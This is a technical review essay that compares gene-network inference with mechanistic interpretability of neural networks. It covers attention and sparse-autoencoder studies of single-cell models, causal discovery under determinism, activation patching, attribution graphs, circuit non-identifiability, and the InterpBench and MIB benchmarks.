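A foundation model might still have learned regulatory relationships that its predictions do not reveal. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers, which process a cell's genes together. At each layer, components called attention heads calculate weights that determine how much one gene's representation draws on another's. The scGPT and Geneformer papers both proposed reading these weights as regulatory edges.

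In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention weights predict the effects of gene knockdowns. For each of 280 perturbed genes in K562 cells, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention weight and checked whether the high-ranking ones changed expression. The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ranking by the correlation between genes in control cells.

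Both did worse than ranking genes by their variance in control cells, a score that doesn't depend on which gene the experimenter knocked down. This ranking gave an AUROC of 0.88, because some genes respond to many perturbations. Combining variance with average expression and the share of zeros gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

In RPE1 cells, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 versus 0.658), but gene-level features scored 0.942, and adding attention to them again barely raised the score. Attention's advantage over correlation therefore doesn't show that it held regulatory information. Attention also did little better than chance at identifying the known direct targets of 54 transcription factors, with an average AUROC of 0.56.

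These results show that attention weights predict knockdown responses poorly. It is less clear whether they contain any information about direct regulation. When Kendiukhov controlled for gene-level expression in K562 cells, attention lost about 76% of its ability to recover known regulatory pairs, while correlation lost about 9%. But in the same paper, Kendiukhov also reports that the regulatory signal in attention kept 97% of its strength after a similar adjustment.

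Kendiukhov also disabled the attention heads that best matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The small drop may be due to how the score was computed, rather than evidence that the "regulatory" heads do not matter. The baseline of 0.704 is the value for attention in layer 13, and if the score still came from that layer, disabling anything later in the network could not have affected it. That would explain why disabling all of layer 14's heads left the score exactly unchanged. The heads that best match known regulation are concentrated in late layers, so the comparison with random heads may have the same flaw.

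*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines a transformer's activations, the values its units take for each gene in a cell, rather than its attention. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these values as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Of the 82,525 features found in Geneformer, 52% corresponded to known biology, such as cell division or DNA repair. Switching off one of these features typically changed the model's output more for the genes associated with it than for others, so Geneformer does use these features.

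Matching features to regulation was much less successful. Kendiukhov checked whether knocking down a transcription factor specifically changed the features for its known targets, and found that it did for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised the number to 5, which suggests that the choice of training cells was not the main problem.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares connections between features with knockdown responses across 282,250 gene pairs. The predicted direction of change matched the measured direction in 56.4% of pairs, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.038. For 36 of the 599 perturbed genes, the predicted targets included more responsive genes than expected (*p* < 0.05), but about 30 would pass this threshold by chance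 alone.

These studies suggest that the models have learned which genes work together but little about which gene controls which. The evidence that they have learned little about control is weaker, because a test can fail to detect regulation that a model has learned. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the attention study has no decisive positive control, such as a model known to contain the correct network, to show that its tests would have detected such a network.

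## What recorded activations reveal about a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a calculation built from many simple units. A typical unit multiplies each value it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit's output on a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, so developers specify how a network learns but not what calculation it performs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that calculation from the network's internals.

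The task closest to gene network inference is to run a trained neural network on many inputs, record every unit's activation, and infer the mechanism without reading the weights or altering the network. Inputs correspond to samples, and units to genes. The restriction to activations is artificial, because anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights. It is still worth studying because most interpretability methods analyse activations (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*).

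*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related comparison between the study of artificial networks and neuroscience. The point-by-point comparison with gene expression data below rests on the mathematics of the two problems and does not come from any of the papers cited here.

### Better data than biologists have

| | Gene expression | Recorded activations |
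|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Often large, especially in single cells | None beyond rounding |
| Samples | 805 microarrays for 4,297 *E. coli* genes | As many inputs as the researcher can run |
| Unmeasured components | Protein activity, signals, chromatin | None |
| Direction of influence | Usually unknown | From earlier layers to later ones |

These advantages remove several limits of gene data. A cascade from A to C and its reverse fit expression data equally well, but if A is in the first layer of a neural network and C is in the third, influence can only run from A to C. If each layer receives values only from the layer before it, A also cannot act on C directly, which rules out the cascade error.

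A researcher who knows what kind of calculation each unit performs can even recover the weights. Suppose a ReLU unit receives values from two earlier units, and the recording contains these three inputs:

| | First earlier unit | Second earlier unit | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

From input 1 to input 2, the first value rises by one and the activation rises by two, so the first weight is 2. From input 1 to input 3, the second value falls by one and the activation rises by one, so the second weight is −1. The constant must then be 1. A unit with 4,296 incoming connections, the number of possible regulators of an *E. coli* gene, would need 4,297 suitable inputs, which are easy to supply.

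The inputs must activate the unit and make its incoming values vary separately. If two earlier units always have the same activation, the recording determines only the sum of their weights. The same problem arises for Meng and Wang's three regulators, which have identical time courses.

Recovering a network's weights does not explain the network. Its developers already have the weights, but they do not know which units and connections produce a particular behaviour, or what those parts compute. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit.

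### When nothing is random

Noise makes gene networks harder to infer, but random variation inside the cell also helps, because it makes a gene vary independently of its regulators. In the feed-forward loop used earlier, B = 0.8 A + noise and C = 0.2 A + 0.6 B + noise. The noise in B lets a regression separate B's effect on C from A's. Without noise, B is exactly 0.8 A and C is exactly 0.68 A. The data then fit a direct effect of 0.68 from A with no effect from B, an effect of 0.85 from B with no direct effect from A, or any mixture of the two.

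This arrangement is common in transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. An early unit can therefore influence a late one both directly and through the layers between. Non-linear functions help to separate these routes. If B is a ReLU unit, its output stops changing with A once its weighted sum becomes negative, but this helps only if the recorded inputs include such cases.

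Determinism is worse for methods that infer connections from conditional independence, such as the PC algorithm. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example with three variables, where A determines B exactly and B influences C. Once A is known, B cannot vary, so B and C are independent given A, and the algorithm deletes the true edge between them. It also deletes the edge between A and C, because they are independent given B. C ends up with no connections, although both A and B predict it.

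*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is general. Causal discovery usually looks for a graph that implies all the independences in the data and no others. When some variables are exact functions of others, there is generally no such graph. The paper mentions neural network interpretability only as a possible application, but *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about circuits, concludes that no graph of the activations can meet the requirement, because every unit is a function of the layer below.

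Some algorithms detect deterministic relations and adjust for them. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), many of these still recover the structure only up to a class of equivalent graphs. Solving for the weights, as in the ReLU example, avoids the problem because it uses the known form of the calculation instead of independence tests.

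### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each column of an expression table belongs to a gene, which is what biologists want to explain, but a column of a neural network's activations may have no clear meaning by itself. Suppose x and y are two uncorrelated properties of a text, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that one unit computes x + y and another computes x − y. Each unit has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each property, so neither unit represents one property alone, but half the sum of the two units' values is x. The researcher therefore has to find the variables as well as the connections between them.

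A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a layer's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about a property, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite two results on this in *Position*. John Hewitt and Percy Liang found that probes can also learn randomly assigned labels, so some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the network's task. Similarly, in gene data,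 one gene's expression can predict another's well even if the first gene doesn't regulate the second.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns an encoder φ, which turns a vector of activations **a** into a list of features, and a decoder ψ, which turns the features back into activations. Training minimises the average of

‖**a** − ψ(φ(**a**))‖² + λ ‖φ(**a**)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, as the Lasso does with coefficients, so only a few features are active on any input. By mid-2024, researchers had used this method to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

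A low value of this objective shows that a sparse description fits the activations, but other sparse descriptions may fit about as well. Autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different features, although Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the features together cover much the same space. Automated tests can also rate features as interpretable even when the network's weights are random. Another study found that autoencoders merge correlated features, which resembles ARACNE's difficulty with ribosomal genes whose expression rises and falls together.

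Independent component analysis of *E. coli* gene expression is ambiguous in the same way, but biologists can compare the gene sets it finds with known regulons, while no comparable list exists of a language model's true features.

Activations also reveal more about what makes a unit respond than about how the unit affects the network's output. Using 50,000 images, Melander and colleagues compared the activation of each channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with its contribution to the network's top-scoring answer. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but its contribution can be, so a highly active unit may be lowering the answer's score.

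Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations and on the contributions reconstructed them almost equally well, with an average R² of 0.84 for activations and 0.85 for contributions. But features based on contributions matched the image classes better, particularly in the middle layers, and were a better guide to which channels the network needed to recognise a class. The R² values did not reflect these differences. Calculating the contributions requires the network's gradients, which a table of activations does not contain.

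### The input as a shared cause

Every unit in a neural network responds to the same input, so units can vary together without being connected. In a cell, the shared cause is often an unmeasured signal, such as the copper that activates CueR. In a neural network, the researcher knows the input but cannot remove its influence by holding it fixed, because then no activation would vary.

Suppose a simple chatbot has a unit H that is active for harmful requests and a unit K that is active for requests mentioning weapons, and only H causes it to refuse. If all the harmful prompts in the recording mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, H and K have identical activations and both predict refusal perfectly. More prompts of the same kind would not show which one causes refusal, but a harmless question about swords in a museum would, because K would be active and the chatbot would still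 answer.

DREAM5 had a similar gap for the factor RhaR, because none of its experiments supplied rhamnose. Running a new prompt takes far less work than running a new experiment on bacteria, but someone still has to think of the prompt that separates the two explanations. Joshi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders also cannot recover sentiment and topic as separate features if the two always change together in the data.

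Joshi and colleagues classify a deliberate change of prompt as an intervention on the input. It is imprecise because it can alter every unit at once. This makes it closer to changing a bacterium's growth medium than to knocking out a gene, and in DREAM5 such environmental changes were less informative than gene knockouts.

### A ring of simulated neurons

Neuroscientists have tested methods of inferring connections from activity on systems whose connections they know. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others, and used a single setting to scale all the weights. With weak weights, the activity mostly reflected the input, while with strong weights the network could sustain its own patterns, as a memory does.

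*Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that when connection weights were strong, a wide range of algorithms inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (Fiete Lab, 2020) reports that this bias remains however much data is collected, even when every neuron is recorded. Hidden neurons and a shortage of samples therefore can't explain it.

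Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the error to a mismatch between the equations that generate the activity and the model used for inference. A small example shows how this can happen. Let A have a standard normal distribution, and let it drive two unconnected neurons:

B = A² + noise  
C = A² + noise

If the noise terms are independent with variance 0.5, a linear regression of C on A and B gives A a coefficient of zero and B a coefficient of 0.8. Even with unlimited data, the regression misses the real connection between A and C and produces a false one between B and C. Including A² in the regression corrects both errors.

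Das and Fiete argue that some mismatch is inevitable in a real brain. It is avoidable for the units of an artificial network because their equations are known, so the result does not rule out recovering weights from activations. The result is more relevant to simplified accounts of a network, such as a linear model of how one feature affects another. Their simulations also used recurrent networks, where activity circulates, while many artificial networks pass values in only one direction.

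As a remedy, they propose briefly suppressing the activity with a simple input and recording just after, while the network is far from equilibrium. They expect even plain correlations from such data could be more accurate than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings. This approach requires the experimenter to disturb the system rather than passively observe it.

Most real recordings also miss many neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examines models that estimate both how neurons respond to a stimulus and how they affect each other. When several sets of parameters fit equally well, the estimates had systematic errors rather than greater variability. Choosing which parameters to include before estimating their values reduced these errors.

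### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so they could check every result.

| Analysis of recorded activity | Finding | What engineers know |
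|---|---|---|
| Each transistor's activity against screen brightness | A few transistors follow brightness closely | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator; in *Donkey Kong*, the two parts of the decoder affect each other | The first link is real and the second is not |
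| Reduction of all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Granger causality also missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*. The analysis used activity averaged over regions of the chip, so it could not have identified connections between individual transistors in any case.

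Jonas and Kording also disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that different games happen to use differently, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

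Jonas and Kording compare these fatal lesions to lethal alleles, gene variants that kill the organism. They also cite Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay on molecular biology, *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, which imagines biologists shooting metal particles at radios to see which damaged parts cause which faults.

The researchers acknowledge that their test was narrow, because they simulated only the start of each game and no game isolates a single operation such as addition. They expect the lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. Someone studying an artificial network often has that kind of control, since they can easily write inputs that differ in one respect.

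Jonas and Kording also set a much higher standard of success than is used for gene networks. They wanted the account of registers, adders and instructions that an engineering student learns, and a method can find true connections without providing such an account. But the chip shows how far apart the two goals are. They had its complete wiring diagram, and an algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found real patterns in it, but this did not bring them close to explaining how the chip works.

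### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question to set out what an interpretability study can claim. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: certain activations accompany refusal | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
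| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same is true of other prompts |

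Probes and sparse autoencoders provide evidence from recorded activations. Even experiments that change the activations can leave several answers open. In the small network studied in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapping activations between runs identified one best set of units, but the different versions of the connections among those units all scored the same.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to establish, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed when one thing changes. This seems too pessimistic for individual activations in a deterministic network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and everything before it unchanged. A biologist cannot return a measured cell to its earlier state and knock out a gene. Their concern is more convincing for concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows which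 change to the activations would alter a model's honesty and nothing else.

They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, and 12.4% were two levels too strong, such as saying that a model "encodes" a property on the basis of a probe. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, classified the claims. Seven models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately, and treating some conventional phrases as harmless lowered the 53.5% figure to 47%.

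The percentages measure only wording, so they don't show how many findings are wrong. Many researchers say "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can predict the property, and the scoring gave no credit for hedges such as "may encode". One paper that described the complete reverse-engineering of a learned algorithm used wording that went beyond its evidence, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

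## What weights and interventions add in trained neural networks

A researcher who can read a network's weights, set any unit to any value and rerun the same input can resolve some of the ambiguities in recorded activations. In the feed-forward loop without noise, for example, B is always 0.8 A and C is always 0.68 A. If holding B at zero while A is 1 lowers C from 0.68 to 0.20, then A contributes 0.20 directly and 0.48 through B.

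### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers replace a component's activation with a fixed value, often zero. Some components are never zero in normal use, so setting them to zero may make the network behave in ways it otherwise would not. A common alternative is the component's average activation over many inputs.

Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same network. A standard test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". To find out which components matter, the researcher does the following:

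1. Choose a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. If Mary gives the apple, the answer is "John".
2. Run the network on both prompts and record every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give one component the activation it had on the counterfactual prompt, and let everything after it recalculate.
4. Measure how much the network's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. The usual measure is the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

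Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component *e* as

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the original prompt, x′ the counterfactual, M_e the component's activation on a prompt, and Y the measured preference.

Patching comes close to an ideal gene knockout because it sets an exact value and compares two otherwise identical runs. It can also act on a single edge, so that C receives the patched value of B while every other unit receives the original. A gene knockout, by contrast, removes the gene's product from all of its targets at once.

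Like a knockout, patching one component changes nothing if another component supplies the same information and either is enough. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping the names tests how the network picks a name, but it can't reveal the components that make the network expect a name at all, because those have the same activation on both prompts.

Exact patching needs two runs of the network for every edge and every input, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges together. It multiplies the difference between an edge's two activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This is accurate only if the rate stays constant. Suppose the output is the ReLU of a single activation, and that activation is −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the counterfactual. Patching raises the output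 from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Here the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the way and 1 for the rest, so the estimate is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is correct.

### Attribution graphs

Since a single unit often has no clear meaning, attribution graphs use learned features instead. They apply to transformers, which alternate attention layers with layers of ordinary units called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between words, and MLPs process it at each word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt in six steps:

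1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict the output of each MLP from the MLP's input and earlier layers, using only a few active features.
2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the largest such replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts.
3. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever the features got wrong, and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches exactly.
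4. Calculate each edge as the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target.
5. Prune the features and edges that contribute little to the output. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Change features in the original network, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

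Freezing the attention patterns makes the effects between features linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. The edges are direct effects, like the entries of W in the linear model of a gene network, but they hold for only one prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge is 2, but it is zero on a prompt that doesn't activate the Texas feature.

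A review of attribution graphs by several laboratories (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) gives a real example of this kind. When Gemma-2 2B, a small language model, completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph showed a feed-forward loop, the structure that causes trouble in gene data: a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

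The corrections guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original network, so they perturb features afterwards. The responses generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis for further experiments.

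They also describe an error that perturbing one prompt at a time might not reveal. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. A graph can trace how a network adds 57 and 39, but finding a general method of addition requires comparing many prompts. The correction terms are often so large that they hide the important paths.

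The original graphs also omitted why attention moved information from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another method, which traces the causes of attention from a single run without patching or a replacement model.

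### Many explanations for one small network

Even perfect interventions may leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to calculate exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could check every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a trained neural network that each calculated XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the unit's activation. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average.

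They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that hold its intermediate values. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". A match was perfect if patching the units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The network contained 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

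When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had just one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

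In the XOR network, every connection and weight is known, and the open question is which simplified description to give. By contrast, two models of a gene network that fit the same data differ in their physical connections, and at most one is right.

The test behind these counts was also lenient, because XOR has only four input combinations and many subnetworks can pass. A circuit with one superfluous connection may count separately from the same circuit without it, and a subnetwork that works in isolation may contribute little when the whole network runs. However, choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments, because no single explanation was the simplest.

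### How much circuits change with the data and settings

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search under slightly different conditions, as Méloux and colleagues did in a 2026 paper on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. When they calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Patching therefore measures an edge's effect exactly for one pair of prompts, but the average effect depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

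To see how this affects whole circuits, they repeated the search with EAP-IG on different sets of prompts and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new data sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

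Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. A Jaccard similarity of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which may be because a resampled collection contains only about 63% of the original prompts, many of them repeated. The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for one of the three tasks, and the circuits for that task were often poor.

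The choice of settings could matter even more. In one test, a Llama model had to continue a phrase with a year later than the one given. Two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, which implies that they shared only three edges. The circuit errors were nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, which suggests that different circuits can account for the behaviour about equally well. On the task with Mary and John, two circuits of six and nine edges shared only one edge. But both circuits gave a different answer from the full network on about 69% of prompts, so their disagreement probably reflects a failed search rather than two good explanations.

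Méloux and colleagues note that some of the instability may come from small samples and approximations, so it does not prove that a unique circuit is impossible to identify. Their measure may also miss a stable core in the circuits, because it counts strong and weak edges equally. They recommend repeating a search on at least 100 resampled collections, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8.

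### Networks with known circuits

To test whether a method finds the right circuit, researchers need networks whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks by compiling programs into transformers. The compiler lists a program's operations, works out which values each can take, and turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head. It then arranges these in layers, gives every variable its own place in the network's running total (the residual stream), and writes out the weights. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In its compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks.

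Such networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables overlap. To make more realistic networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits, nearly all of which came from compiled programs. During training, they patched the same variable in the program and the network and penalised any difference in the outputs. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit influenced the output.

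Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on edges to decide which to keep, had the best AUROCs overall, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did poorly. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because training to perfect accuracy left very small gradients, and EAP depends on gradients. As with GeneNetWeaver's Gaussian noise, a feature of the artificial data may have determined the ranking.

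Even here, the "true" circuit depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros instead, some components outside it did too. The networks are also very small and perform one task each, so a method that works on them may not work on a large language model.

### A shared benchmark

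Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. Besides the sentences about Mary and John, the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track is for finding which components and connections produce a behaviour, and the other is for finding where a network stores a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in an addition.

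In the circuit track, a method ranks all the edges. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then larger shares up to 50%, and patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the preference for the correct answer, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every edge patched. If the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 and the fully patched one prefers "John" by 4, a circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components favouring "John" might prefer "Mary" by 6, for a faithfulness of 1.25.

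The benchmark summarises the curve of f against circuit size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a circuit that outperforms the full network raises it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full network's performance counts as an error.

EAP-IG was among the best methods in the circuit track. Patching each edge exactly was sometimes worse. For one model on the name task, it had a CPR of 1.21, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG. This is probably because exact patching tests each edge alone, while the benchmark removes many edges together, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

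In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the network's own units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions in the activations hold a variable, performed best. The benchmark scores a method by patching the variable and checking how often the answer changes as expected. When the variable was a city's continent in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS averaged 75% across layers and sparse autoencoders averaged 64%.

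MIB became a community contest later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and one team entered two in the variable track. The best circuit method depended on the metric. One team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign, much as TIGRESS favours regulators that recur across samples. This method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in seven of nine comparisons. Its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's in eight comparisons and much worse in the ninth.

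In the variable track, non-linear versions of DAS raised the continent score to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can "find" a variable that the network does not represent, which is also a known problem with probes.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether combining methods helps, as it had in DREAM5's community network. They averaged the edge scores of plain EAP and two forms of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which learns by optimisation which edges the network doesn't need.

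| Method | CPR, GPT-2, names | CPR, Qwen-2.5, names | CPR, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three EAP methods did not improve results overall, probably because all three rely on similar gradients and make similar mistakes. Adding a different kind of method helped, as it did in DREAM5, but it improved only CPR. The combined circuits performed the tasks more strongly but did not match the full network more closely. The test covered only three combinations of model and task.

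Like DREAM, the contest scored all entries the same way on a private test set, which for the name task contained names absent from the public data. It withheld prompts, whereas DREAM withheld the true network or disguised the genes. Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so MIB mostly measures what happens when an intervention removes the edges outside the proposed circuit, which makes it closer to CausalBench than to DREAM5. Because so few teams entered, the contest also provides much weaker evidence of the typical accuracy of current methods than DREAM5 did with its 29 entries.

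MIB includes one InterpBench model with a known circuit, on which the methods ranked differently. The form of EAP-IG that did best overall on ordinary models had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for plain EAP and 0.81 for the other form of EAP-IG. One small model isn't enough to determine which method is best, but the result shows that a method with a high faithfulness score doesn't always identify edges accurately.

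### Stating assumptions, and whether an explanation must be unique

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often present a good score as proof of a mechanism. A patching experiment supports a claim about a circuit only under the assumptions that the circuit includes every route that matters, that the patch does not activate a route the network normally leaves unused, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour being studied.

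Patching can mislead by activating a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose one unit is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterfactual but has no effect on the output. A second unit is 0 on both prompts but would change the output if it moved. If a researcher patches only the sum of the two units, changing it from 1 to its counterfactual value of −1 and spreading the change equally between them, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes, although neither unit normally contributes to the difference in output between the two prompts. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of illusion in language models in 2024.

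Lin and Liu want researchers to state in each paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they support it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterevidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For sparse autoencoders, one assumption is that the features are the network's own basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues later challenged this assumption when they found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

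Their evidence that the field needs such a rule is uneven. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a validation score as support for a causal claim. However, they chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed any in the main text.

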